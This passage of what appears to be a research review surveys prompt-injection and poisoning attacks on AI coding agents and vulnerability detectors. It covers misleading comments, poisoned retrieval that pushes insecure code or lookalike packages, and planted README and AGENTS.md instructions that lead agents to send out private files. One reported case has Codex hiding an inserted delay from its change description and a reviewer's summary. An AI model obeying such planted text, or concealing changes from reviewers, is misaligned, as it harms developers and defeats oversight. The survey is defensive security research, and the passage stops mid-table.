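One defence is to tell the model that comments are untrusted. Wu and Nita-Rotaru compared this with defences that keep comments out of some or all of the analysis. The table shows how often the attack reversed a correct verdict from each of the four detectors.

| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100% |
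| Instruction to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Same, and reason from the code first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100% |
| Separate first analysis without comments | 49.6% | 0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
| Removal of comments that the code can't confirm | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The instruction made little difference to three of the detectors. Their answers often described the comment as untrusted, but OpenVul and VulTrial later repeated its claim as fact.

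Analyzing the code first without the comment helps only if later steps don't override the result. This approach protected VulnLLM-R completely but barely helped VulTrial, in which several models debate the verdict and those that later see the comment can persuade the others to abandon the first analysis.

Removing unconfirmed comments gave the lowest figures, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The attacking model could revise its comments against the detector with the other defences in place, whereas the researchers tested removal only on comments the model had already developed. An attacker who adapted to the filter might do better.

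Removal can also discard useful information. When Liu and Gao deleted all assurances from the analyser's notes, deepseek-chat's vulnerability detection rate fell by 10 percentage points in cases where the notes had been true. Thornton advises against stripping comments because doing so lowered DeepSeek's detection rate from 93% to 89%. This is weak evidence, since a difference of the same size between DeepSeek's results with and without misleading comments was not statistically significant.

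Thornton had more success adding warnings from static analysers and asking the models to verify them, which raised the overall detection rate to 96.9%. These warnings are alarms, the kind of claim that most of the models Liu and Gao tested tended to check.

Liu and Gao also looked for a way to keep true assurances while exposing false ones. Rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 18 points in the first set of functions. The gain in a second set was 8 points, which could have been chance. Printing the cited line of code beside the assurance had no effect, even though the line contradicted it.

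Moving the check into a separate request gave a more reliable improvement. The first request compared every claim with the code, and the review request then included the confirmed claims and a list of the refuted ones. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. Withholding the refuted claims had helped less in earlier tests, so listing them as false seems to matter. A second model, qwen-plus, gained 6 points, which could have been chance.

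## Experiments that poison the documents an agent retrieves

In the tests of model judgement, researchers gave the false claim directly to the model, but in a large documentation collection, a search first has to find the false page. Retrieval poisoning means adding or altering documents in the collection so that searches return them and they change what the model writes. Researchers have used it to make models write insecure code and code that imports an attacker's package. But most of the models they tested answered a single request and could not search again, run the code or look up a package.

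### From a request to code

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, divide a realistic retrieval system into four stages. For code generation, they work like this:

1. A program splits each manual, code file or web page into passages. An embedding model turns every passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. These lists form the index.
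2. When a developer asks for code, the system turns the request into numbers in the same way and finds the passages with the closest lists.
3. A slower model, the reranker, reads each of these passages together with the request and keeps the best ones. Simpler systems skip this stage.
4. The system puts the top *k* passages into the model's input along with the request, and the model writes the code. A common value of *k* is 10.

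A poisoned document therefore has to meet two conditions. The search must return it, and the model must then use it. As a formula:

P(effect) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted given retrieved)

Here is an example with invented numbers. A company's collection has 100,000 passages, and an attacker has poisoned 10 of them, or 0.01%. If the search picked ten passages at random, it would return a poisoned one about once in a thousand requests. But a search picks passages by topic, and all ten poisoned passages are about the company's payment library. For requests about that library, suppose the search returns a poisoned passage 60% of the time and the model adopts its advice in half of those cases. The chance of an effect is then

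0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

so 200 such requests a month would produce about 60 bad answers. If a reranker halves the first factor, the number falls to 30. If the model instead checks what it reads and adopts the advice only 10% of the time, it falls to 12. With both changes, it falls to 6.

The two conditions come from work on general question answering. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose a question and a false answer, then took a collection of 2,681,468 texts and added five that supported the false answer. In one set of questions, the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attack works only when the search returns more poisoned texts than texts with the correct answer.

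Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the question. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *POISONCRAFT*, dropped that assumption and tried to make a model recommend the attacker's website whatever the user asked. They poisoned 0.5% of the collection, or 5,000 documents per million.

### Insecure code as an example to copy

*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a collection of code examples includes vulnerable ones. The researchers used about 12,000 functions in C, C++, Java and Python, each with a vulnerable version from a real project and the version that fixed it. The collection held the fixed versions, and for each request the researchers added the vulnerable function that best matched it. The model then received one example retrieved from the collection.

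The experiment compared two retrievers. JINA uses embeddings, and BM25 is an older method that matches words shared by the query and the document. The table shows the share of generated code that a judging model classed as vulnerable.

| Model | JINA, clean collection | JINA, one vulnerable example added | BM25, clean collection | BM25, one vulnerable example added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 27% | 30% |
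| Llama-3 8B | 18% | 34% | 22% | 28% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 29% | 48% | 27% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% | 44% | 28% | 33% |

In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, one poisoned function in 12,000 raised the share of generated code that was vulnerable from 29% to 48%. That 19-point increase is a large effect for one function, but it is smaller than their claim that one poisoned example can compromise 48% of the generated code.

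The retrievers differ mainly in the first factor. JINA returned a vulnerable example for 38% of requests and BM25 for only 5%. JINA also ranked the right code first for 79% of requests, against 14% for BM25. A retriever that is better at finding relevant code will also find more of the poisoned code that is relevant.

For CodeLlama with JINA, the rate of vulnerable code rose by 19 points, and 38% of requests retrieved a vulnerable example. If the other requests were unaffected, retrieving one made vulnerable code about 50 points more likely (19 ÷ 38). The same calculation gives an impossible 120 points for BM25, where CodeLlama's rate rose by 6 points although only 5% of requests retrieved a vulnerable example. Something else must explain part of that rise, perhaps errors by the judging model, which agreed with human reviewers in 72% to 84% of cases, depending on the language.

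An attacker who doesn't know the requests needs to add far more vulnerable examples. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues chose examples to match common kinds of function in the collection. Adding examples equal to 20% of the collection, about 2,400 functions, raised CodeLlama's rate with JINA from 29% to 36%. They had to add 9,642 examples to get a vulnerable one retrieved for 35% of requests, whereas one example was enough to reach 38% when they knew the request.

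These examples came from ordinary projects whose developers had made mistakes. The same effect could therefore occur without an attacker if a company indexes old code and the search returns a faulty function that someone has since fixed elsewhere.

### Examples built for one weakness

In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) created poisoned examples by taking sound functions and removing a safety check from each while keeping the task the same. In one case, the original function lets a user download a log file and checks that the requested file is in the log folder. The poisoned version omits the check, so a user could request other files on the server. The researchers also added a comment claiming that the code was safe.

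They put 85 such functions, covering ten kinds of weakness in Java and C, into a collection of 12,053 sound ones. The poisoned functions made up 0.7% of the total, with only one for each planned request. The search, which included a reranker, returned the matching poisoned function among its top three results for all 85 requests. The table shows how many of the 85 answers contained the planned weakness. CodeGuarder is a defence that adds security advice to the model's input.

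| Model | No defence | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 | 34 |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 | 51 |

When the researchers replaced the poisoned functions with sound ones, 25 of Code Llama's 85 answers still had the weakness. With the poisoned functions, 79 answers had it when false comments said the code was safe, and 77 had it without those comments. So the model was mostly copying the code, and the comments added little. False comments of this kind also had almost no effect in Thornton's experiment.

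CodeGuarder works almost entirely on the second factor. Where the researchers reported retrieval results with the defence in place, the search still returned 84 of the 85 poisoned functions, but the model copied the weakness less often.

The perfect retrieval rate is less surprising than it looks, because each request described the function that the researchers had poisoned. Rewording the requests made little difference, with 78 successes instead of 79. Requests from an unrelated benchmark are a better guide to accidental exposure. The search returned a poisoned function for 8 of 50, and the weakness appeared in 6 of those 8 answers:

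8/50 × 6/8 = 6/50, or 12%

The rates also depend on which model judges the answers. GLM-5.1, the judge for the main results, found the weakness in 80% of the answers Qwen produced without a defense, while a second judge found it in all of them. All three models that wrote the code were small, and the researchers had turned off their built-in reasoning.

### Manuals that recommend the attacker's package

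In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) studied how poisoned documentation can lead developers to install malicious packages. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that most programs import from a public registry, where anyone can upload them. The attacker alters programming manuals and code examples so that they recommend a lookalike package, such as `matplotlib_safe` instead of the popular plotting package `matplotlib`. If the model follows the advice, its code imports the lookalike, and a developer who installs it runs the attacker's code.

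The attacker in this study can add documents but can't change or delete existing ones, and doesn't know the exact requests but has many similar ones. Ye and colleagues poisoned the documents that those similar requests retrieved, then tested the attack on requests they had held back. They counted a success when the lookalike appeared in an import statement in the model's answer, but nobody installed anything.

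They tested 21 lookalike names in Python, Rust and JavaScript. The table gives success rates for five of them on four of the models.

| Real package | Lookalike name | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python) | "safe" added | 67.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
| numpy (Python) | one letter changed | 19.4% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| requests (Python) | misspelled | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
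| scraper (Rust) | two letters added | 63.3% | 67.3% | 46.9% | 95.9% |
| uuid (JavaScript) | "safe" added | 10.3% | 1.3% | 3.8% | 5.1% |

The paper's summary gives success rates of over 50% for popular packages such as matplotlib and seaborn, but these are the best cases. Across the six larger models tested, only GPT-4o mini exceeded 50% for matplotlib, and only 2 of 30 combinations of model and lookalike name did for seaborn. The seaborn rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on 15 requests.

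In the matplotlib tests, an average of 7.4 of the ten retrieved documents were poisoned, but the attack's success rate ranged from 3.2% with GPT-4 Turbo to 67.7% with GPT-4o mini. Nearly all of that difference must come from how readily each model followed the poisoned advice.

The models seem to have recognised misspellings, since packages with names that looked like typing errors were usually imported less often than those with a reassuring word or version number in the name. But the meaning of the names had surprisingly little effect. When the lookalike for seaborn had the word "malware" in its name, the six models still imported it in 20% to 53% of answers.

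Ye and colleagues also varied how many documents they poisoned, using matplotlib and DeepSeek-V3. The attack began to succeed more often once they had poisoned more than 3% of the documents that mention matplotlib, which was 0.01% of the whole collection. The 3% figure is more informative, because adding unrelated documents to the collection would reduce the 0.01% without making the attack much harder. In the main tests, they poisoned 0.02% to 0.27% of the collection for Python and Rust packages and 0.81% to 2.81% for JavaScript.

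The attack weakened when the system used a different retriever from the one the attacker had prepared for. With GPT-4o mini, the attack's success rate for the package sklearn fell from 45.2% to 12.9% with one alternative retriever and to zero with two others. Nie and colleagues found a similar weakness in earlier attacks on general question answering. Splitting documents into small passages broke up the text that made poisoned documents rank highly, and rerankers then tended to reject the pieces. An attack designed for split documents survived much better. A short function like those in *CodePoisonRAG* may also fit into one passage and so avoid being split.

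### What changes when an agent does the searching

A coding agent differs from these systems on both factors. It decides what to search for, and inside a repository it often opens files by name or searches for exact words, so there may be no embedding index to poison. It can also search the open web, but none of the three code-generation studies measured whether a poisoned page would rank highly in a public search engine.

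Searching repeatedly could help or hurt. *KidnapRAG* (2026) reports that systems that alternate between searching and reasoning resist older poisoning attacks better because they can ignore documents that don't fit. It also reports that an attack using several linked documents still misled them. The survey *SoK* (2026) notes that each additional search could expose the system to planted content. In a made-up example where each search has a 5% chance of returning a poisoned page, five independent searches have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of returning at least one.

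Running the code exposes bad advice only when the code fails. If a manual names a package that doesn't exist, the installation produces an error, and the agent will probably go back to the usual package. But as Ye and colleagues point out, an attacker can register the name, even after poisoning the manuals. The package may then work as expected, so the agent has to find out whether it is the one the developer meant. Vulnerable code is even harder to catch by running it. The log download without its safety check works correctly for every ordinary request, so it would pass any test that didn't include a malicious one.

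Bagmar and Saraf (2026) provide the closest measurements on current agents in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. They asked agents to set up small Python projects whose setup files named a wrong package, an untrusted source or a version with a known vulnerability. The agents found these files in the project, so the experiment tests whether agents follow such files but provides little evidence about whether they would retrieve them from a larger collection. It covered nine combinations of model and harness across Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor.

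Agents caught obvious misspellings of package names in nearly every run. Results varied for plausible variants, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught them in 30 of 30 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19, while Cursor caught them in 2. Most combinations of model and harness installed packages from an untrusted server on the same machine. No agent refused to install a vulnerable version in any of 270 runs, although Opus 4.8 often mentioned the vulnerability after installing the package. None of the four harnesses automatically checked whether a package existed, where it came from or whether its version was safe.

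One result suggests that agents may resist installing a lookalike package that they find only in a retrieved manual. In one project, an error message told the agent to install a package that was missing from the README and the list of dependencies. All nine combinations refused in every run, and agents cited the package's absence from those files in the records. An agent might be just as suspicious of a package recommended on a web page, at least when it is adding to a project that already lists its packages, since a new project would have no list to check against.

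Two other studies tested closely related attacks. *EVOMAL* (2026) poisoned a library of reusable tools from which coding agents retrieve examples. Agents on six models reproduced the planted code in tools they wrote in 20.3% to 41.8% of the relevant tasks. This is good evidence that agents copy from what they retrieve, but the library contained tools rather than documentation. *NameTrap* (2026) showed that misleading variable names can steer coding agents towards vulnerable code, and noted that an attacker could publish such code in a tutorial. The researchers didn't publish such a tutorial themselves, so they didn't test whether an agent's search would find it.

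There appears to be no published experiment that poisons a documentation index or web results and then measures what a current coding agent builds. Ye and colleagues say their attack worked on Cursor and Copilot, but they show only an example and give no success rate. The percentages from the three code-generation studies are therefore not estimates for today's agents. The finding most likely to apply to them is that a few poisoned documents are enough if they match the request. Copied vulnerabilities also seem more likely than lookalike packages to get past an agent's checks, because an ordinary run wouldn't reveal them.

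### Who can add a document

All these experiments begin with the poisoned document already in the collection. In practice, the attacker has to get it there, which adds a factor to the formula:

P(effect) = P(admitted) × P(retrieved given admitted) × P(adopted given retrieved)

The first factor can be high for a public site that anyone can edit. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and anyone can post code to GitHub or an answer to Stack Overflow. The attacker's text then has to compete with everything else on the subject, and the attacker usually has to guess what people will ask.

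An internal collection is harder to poison because an outsider would first need an account with write access or help from an employee. But many internal collections include outside material. Ye and colleagues argue that companies often fill their databases with web pages, and that reviewers would miss some poisoned ones. They expect the risk to be lower inside companies but still widespread, although they tested no company's database. Gadey and colleagues similarly assume that the attacker publishes a dataset and waits for someone to add it to a collection. Shao and colleagues mention company portals and wikis that accept users' text without strict checks.

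Someone who can write to an internal collection has advantages over an outsider. Project plans and code reviews make colleagues' requests easier to predict, and there may be at most one other page about the company's own payment library. The model's training data also doesn't cover that library, so the model can't detect unusual advice about it. A package called `matplotlib_safe` competes with thousands of correct examples in the training data, but a false line about an internal tool may be the only information the agent has.

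## Experiments that plant instructions in READMEs and instruction files

A planted instruction gives the agent an extra task, unlike a false line about an internal tool. Training on the instruction hierarchy should stop agents from obeying such instructions in tool output, but setup documentation is a hard case because the user has asked the agent to follow it.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to install a project whose README lists seven steps. Six are genuine, and the seventh sends a file from the developer's machine to an outside server. Genuine setup steps also download scripts, read settings files and contact remote servers, so the harmful step may differ from them only in which file it sends and who owns the server.

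### Five hundred READMEs with an added step

*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReadSecBench, a benchmark for measuring how often agents carry out instructions planted in READMEs. It uses 500 READMEs from open-source projects, 100 each in Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript. An annotator added an instruction to the setup or requirements section of each README, and two others checked that it looked plausible there.

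The main experiments used Claude Computer Use, an agent that can operate a desktop as well as a terminal, with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released that model in February 2025, so it was already a year old when the paper appeared. An attack counted as successful only if the private file reached a server that the researchers ran. They varied three things:

- **Wording.** The instruction was a direct command, a suggestion, a request on behalf of the team or a statement of company policy.
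- **Location.** It was in the README itself or in a document between one and five links away.
- **Kind of action.** It called for a shell command, a task in an application (such as uploading a file to a shared drive) or an email to a colleague.

The paper's summary gives success rates of up to 85%. Direct commands worked best, at about 84% according to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*. The agent often treated suggestions as optional and skipped them. Instructions one or two links away from the README worked better than those in the README itself, but success fell when they were deeper. Help Net Security gives about 91% for two links, which is higher than the 85% maximum in the paper's summary.

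The agent was much more likely to upload the file than to email it. In a smaller set of trials, with seven for each combination, it uploaded the file in 6 of 7 trials and emailed it in 1 of 7 when the instruction was in the README. When the instruction was one link away, it uploaded the file in 7 of 7 and emailed it in 2 of 7. Both actions would have sent the file off the machine, so the agent seems to have avoided email in particular rather than data leaks in general. The programming language and the instruction's position in the README made little difference.

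Kao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a Gemini Pro model and gpt-oss-20b in a simulation with no real files or network. The models called a function that would have leaked data in 46% to 79% of cases. These figures count attempts, so they aren't comparable with the 85%. Another agent, OpenDevin, issued the correct command to send the file, but its container blocked outgoing traffic and kept the file private. The researchers call this "a capability gap, not a security gap", which understates the container's role, since blocking network traffic is an ordinary security measure.

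### Whether people or filters notice

Fifteen people from a European university, most of them with technical backgrounds, each reviewed three of the altered READMEs. None identified the planted instruction. In 24 of the 45 reviews, participants reported nothing abnormal. In 18, they mentioned only grammar or awkward phrasing, and in 3 they expressed vague unease about something else in the text.

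The researchers asked the participants to improve the README's clarity and did not mention security. They chose this task to imitate everyday reading, so the result doesn't show whether a reviewer looking for an attack would find the instruction. The group was also small, with 15 people. Even if 18% of people given this task would notice the instruction, the chance that none of 15 would is about 5% (0.82^15).

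The researchers then tested 12 scanners from the toolkit LLM Guard, which they class as rule-based, and six language models as detectors. Eight of the scanners detected none of the attacks. The table shows the share of documents that the other detectors flagged as unsafe.

| Detector | README with nothing planted | Instruction in the README | Instruction in a linked file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymize (scanner) | 90% | 100% | 90% |
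| BanCode (scanner) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings (scanner) | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptInjection (scanner) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The scanners' high detection rates are of little use because the scanners also flag many harmless READMEs. BanCode looks for executable code, which most setup guides contain, and BanSubstrings used a list of forbidden words that included "test" and "hello". If 10 of 10,000 READMEs contained a planted instruction, BanCode would flag 9 of them, along with about 8,990 harmless ones.

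The best models, GPT-4o and o3, did much better, catching 90% of the instructions in the README itself and flagging no harmless files. The models had only a short prompt asking whether the README was safe, and the researchers describe the results as a lower bound. These results are better than the paper's conclusion suggests, which is that neither kind of defence detects attacks reliably without too many false alarms. That conclusion does hold for linked files, where no model caught more than 30%. The true false-alarm rate could also be slightly above the reported zero. At 1%, GPT-4o would produce about 100 false alarms for every 9 real detections in the example above.

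When asked only whether a README was safe, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged just 30% of those with a planted instruction. The same model powered the agent in the main experiments, so distraction by the installation task doesn't fully explain the agent's failure there.

### How the user's task changes the risk

An agent treats the same repository differently depending on whether a developer asks it to set up the project, run its tests or fix a bug. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Payload* with CIPR, a benchmark built from 20 real projects. They planted code in a configuration file for the setup task and in a test file for the other tasks. The code tried to send a file to a server they controlled.

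The file contains code that runs, whereas a planted instruction in a README is a request to the agent. The code would also work against a person who ran the tests. CIPR therefore measures whether agents notice hostile content during ordinary work more than whether they obey it.

The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4, and nobody approved its actions. The researchers combined four tasks, four styles of request, three sets of additional guidance, 20 projects and two ways of hiding the code:

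4 × 4 × 3 × 20 × 2 = 1,920 runs

The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the file reached the server. The alert rate is the share in which the agent flagged the planted content or refused to run it.

| Task | Attack success rate | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

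The attack succeeded about five times as often when the agent ran the tests as when it fixed a bug, though the planted code was in a test file in both cases. When fixing a bug, the agent was more selective about the code it inspected and ran, so it often never executed the planted code. The lower success rate doesn't show that the agent was careful, since it raised an alert in only 1.3% of the bug-fixing runs.

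The difference between testing and setup also comes from what happened after the agent read the poisoned file. In the runs without additional guidance, the agent read the file less often in testing (72.3% of runs) than in setup (86.4%), but when it had read the file, the attack succeeded more often in testing (51.3%) than in setup (26.4%). In the project axios, the agent read the configuration file during setup, noticed a suspicious command and warned the user before running it. During testing, it treated the poisoned file as part of the test tooling and ran it. The comparison is imperfect because the two tasks used different files, and an odd command may stand out more in a short configuration file.

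The style of the request mattered less. Very terse requests lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%, apparently because the agent did less. In one project, it ran six test commands after the standard request but only two after a terse one, and those two didn't reach the planted code. Terse requests also lowered its task completion rate from 62.3% to 54.7%.

### When an alert comes too late

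Some runs included skills (reusable task instructions), and some of these also included security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. With skills alone, the attack success rate was 25.5% and the alert rate was 10.1%. Adding the rules raised the alert rate to 14.8%, but attacks succeeded in 22.3% of runs, almost the same as the 22.6% with no guidance.

An agent can raise an alert and still let the attack succeed. Take a request to run the tests:

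1. The agent starts the whole test suite with one command.
2. The planted code runs with the tests and sends the file.
3. A test fails, so the agent opens the test files to find out why.
4. It notices the planted code and warns the user.

CIPR counts this run as both a successful attack and an alert. The warning lets the user change the exposed passwords, but it comes after the file has been sent. To prevent the leak, either the agent would have to read the test files before step 1, or something outside the model would have to block the outgoing request.

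The rules looked most useful during setup, where the agent tends to read the file first. Across the four styles of request, successful attacks fell from 42 to 30 of 160 runs when the rules were added alongside the skills, and alerts rose from 50 to 68. The drop in attacks is small enough to be chance, but it fits the idea that a rule helps when the agent reads the file before running code.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues repeated the no-guidance runs with other combinations of model and harness. Codex was no safer with GPT-5.5, at a rate of 23.0%, than with GPT-5.4, at 22.6%. OpenCode, an open-source harness, had a rate of 7.7% with GPT-5.4, and Claude Code had 6.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Running tests was the riskiest task in every combination.

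Not all of that difference can be credited to caution. In the same inventory of runs, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 36.8% of its tasks, OpenCode completed 20.6%, and Claude Code completed none of 610. Either the check for completed tasks failed on Claude Code or the agent rarely got far enough to finish, and an agent that does less work runs less of the planted code.

### Instruction files

A planted instruction in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md should be more dangerous than one in a README, because the harness presents those two files as the user's own instructions. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested two stages of such an attack. In the first, the agent reads hostile content in a web page or document during an ordinary task, and the attack succeeds if the agent copies a harmful standing rule into its own instruction file. In the second, the rule is already in the file, and the attack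 succeeds if the agent acts on it during a later task. Each stage had 30 cases for instruction files.

| Agent | Wrote the rule into its file | Acted on a rule already there | Obeyed an instruction in other content, same session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 23 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

Codex, but not Claude Code, obeyed the instruction file far more often than instructions it met in emails, files or web pages. Codex's result is what one would expect from the instruction hierarchy. The columns use different cases, so this isn't a controlled test of where the instruction arrives, but the different cases alone are unlikely to explain Codex's gap of 12 cases in 30.

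The first column is more worrying for a team that reviews changes to its instruction file, because an attacker who can't edit the file may be able to get the agent to edit it. The agent would then load the attacker's rule in every later session.

These rates are high partly because Li and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked on another agent, OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A language model generated the attacks, and after 1,500 samples, about 20% of the first-stage cases and 46% of the second-stage cases had passed this test. On two older benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 no more than 1% of the time. So the same models can look nearly immune or highly vulnerable, depending on how researchers choose the attacks.

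The harness also made a large difference. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenClaw acted on the poisoned instruction file in 86.7% of cases and Claude Code in 13.3%. Some of that gap may come from selecting cases where the attack worked on OpenClaw. The safer agent again completed the user's own task less often, with Claude Code doing so in 36.7% of these cases and OpenClaw in 83.3%.

### A dependency that rewrites AGENTS.md

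An attacker may also change the instruction file through a package that the project uses. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (20 April 2026, according to Vaughan's 2026 *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*) demonstrates this on Codex. The company's security testers wrote a malicious library and added it to a small program. A developer then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. When Codex built the program, the library's code ran and created an AGENTS.md file with hostile instructions.

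Codex followed the planted instructions. It inserted a five-minute delay into the program, left the delay out of its description of the change, and added a comment that led the model summarising the pull request to omit the delay too. A reviewer who relied on the summary would have seen only the new greeting, although the delay was visible in the code.

NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment. It is fair for the demonstration as built, because the program already imports the malicious library, which could have caused the delay without the agent's help.

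The agent mainly helps the attacker hide the delay and keep it in place. It writes the delay into the project's own code under an innocent description, and the delay stays there even if the team later removes the library. An attacker could also ask for changes that are hard to program in advance, because the agent can adapt them to the code it finds. The demonstration covers only one scenario and gives no success rate.

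A second demonstration needed no malicious code in the repository. In June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for security research on AI, showed that Claude Code could give an attacker control of a developer's machine while trying to fix a harmless-looking setup error. According to 0DIN's *clone this repo and i own your machine*, the attacker gets remote access with the developer's permissions and can reach passwords and keys. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) lists the same dangers.

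The attack exploits agents' helpful habit of acting on error messages. Scanning the repository before starting the agent would not be enough to catch it, because the files contain nothing overtly malicious. This too shows only that the attack can work, not how often it does.

### Comparing the rates

The table puts the main results side by side. The CIPR figures are for runs without additional guidance.

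| Study | Agent and model | What the attacker altered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kao and colleagues | Claude Computer Use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | README or linked file | Up to 85% |
| Zhu, Zhao and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Configuration or test file | 22.6% |
| Zhu, Zhao and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.5 | Configuration or test file | 23.0% |
| Zhu, Zhao and colleagues | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Configuration or test file | 6.6% |
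| Li and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.4 | AGENTS.md | 63.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CLAUDE.md | 13.3% |

The 85% rate for a model from early 2025 isn't directly comparable with CIPR's rates of 7% to 23% for models from 2026. The 85% comes from the conditions where the planted instructions worked best, whereas the CIPR figures average over every task and style of request. In CIPR's worst combinations, the rate was 52.5%. The studies also altered different files, and none of them repeated the README experiment with a newer model. Newer models may well resist better, but these figures aren't enough to estimate by how much.

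A high maximum success rate shows that the agent leaks data most of the time under some conditions. This matters for a determined attacker, who can choose the best wording and location but can't choose the user's task or harness. It doesn't estimate the risk of opening an arbitrary repository, which also depends on how common such text is in public repositories. An average success rate depends on the mix of conditions the researchers chose. Even a low average can be enough for an attacker who isn't targeting anyone in particular. At 6.6%, a poisoned repository would succeed against about seven of every 100 developers who opened it with an agent.

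*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) describes a test, commissioned by Anthropic, of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code's Auto Mode, where a safety classifier replaces the user's approval of each action. The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the 720 runs were independent, the true rate for such attacks would probably be below about 0.4% (3 ÷ 720). If repeated runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test effectively has only 72 observations, and the limit is about 4% (3 ÷ 72).

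Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. wunderwuzzi then built an attack specifically for this setup, starting from a request to summarise a website, and got code to run on the machine in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. Willison (2026) accepts a reader's objection that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. The attack exploited the agent's working environment, so training the model to ignore planted instructions would not have stopped it.

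## Planted text and attacks found in public repositories

Experiments with planted instructions show how agents respond after reading them, but not how often agents encounter them in practice. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub for text hidden from people but readable by agents. They found 43 attacks in about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, and 4 in the READMEs of two million repositories.

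An issue is a bug report or request that someone files with a project. Many projects now run a triage agent, which reads each new issue to label it or find duplicates. The agent often has a token, a credential that lets it change the repository.

### How the researchers found hidden text

GitHub displays issues and READMEs as formatted pages, while an agent usually receives the raw text. HTML comments appear only in the raw text, so a maintainer and their agent can read different versions of the same issue.

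Nakibly and Babo first searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After filtering, 123 candidates remained, and 116 were false positives. Many came from people discussing prompt injection or from ordinary English such as "new instructions". Searching for hidden text avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on wording.

The main data consist of every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million items. Another 47.6 million come from GH Archive, a partial public record of GitHub activity, which supplied the comments and some older items. The researchers narrowed these down in four steps:

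1. A program extracted the HTML comments and discarded standard markers left by known bots. This left 4,902,477 items with hidden text, or 3.4%.
2. A fast model, GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged 34,448 of these as possibly aimed at an AI agent. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, kept 13,141.
3. The researchers compared the hidden text with each project's templates, the forms that GitHub copies into new issues and pull requests. In 7,890 items, all the hidden text came from a template, so the person who filed the item had not written it.
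4. They reviewed the other 5,251 items by hand, looking at the project and, where relevant, its code. They accepted 2,281 as text directed at AI agents, about 16 per million items searched.

The README search used a similar process, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the classifier, and also looked for invisible characters, white text and hidden page elements. It found text aimed at agents in 107 repositories, and 105 of these used HTML comments. One repository used invisible characters, which are common in attack demonstrations, to hide a request that models praise a particular contributor's work.

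### What people use hidden text for

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. By this definition, a project owner who targets visitors' agents is an attacker, but one who plants text to test the project's own agent is not. Nakibly and Babo distinguish three other uses of hidden text.

| Use | Issues, pull requests and comments | Repositories with such a README | Example |
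|---|---|---|---|
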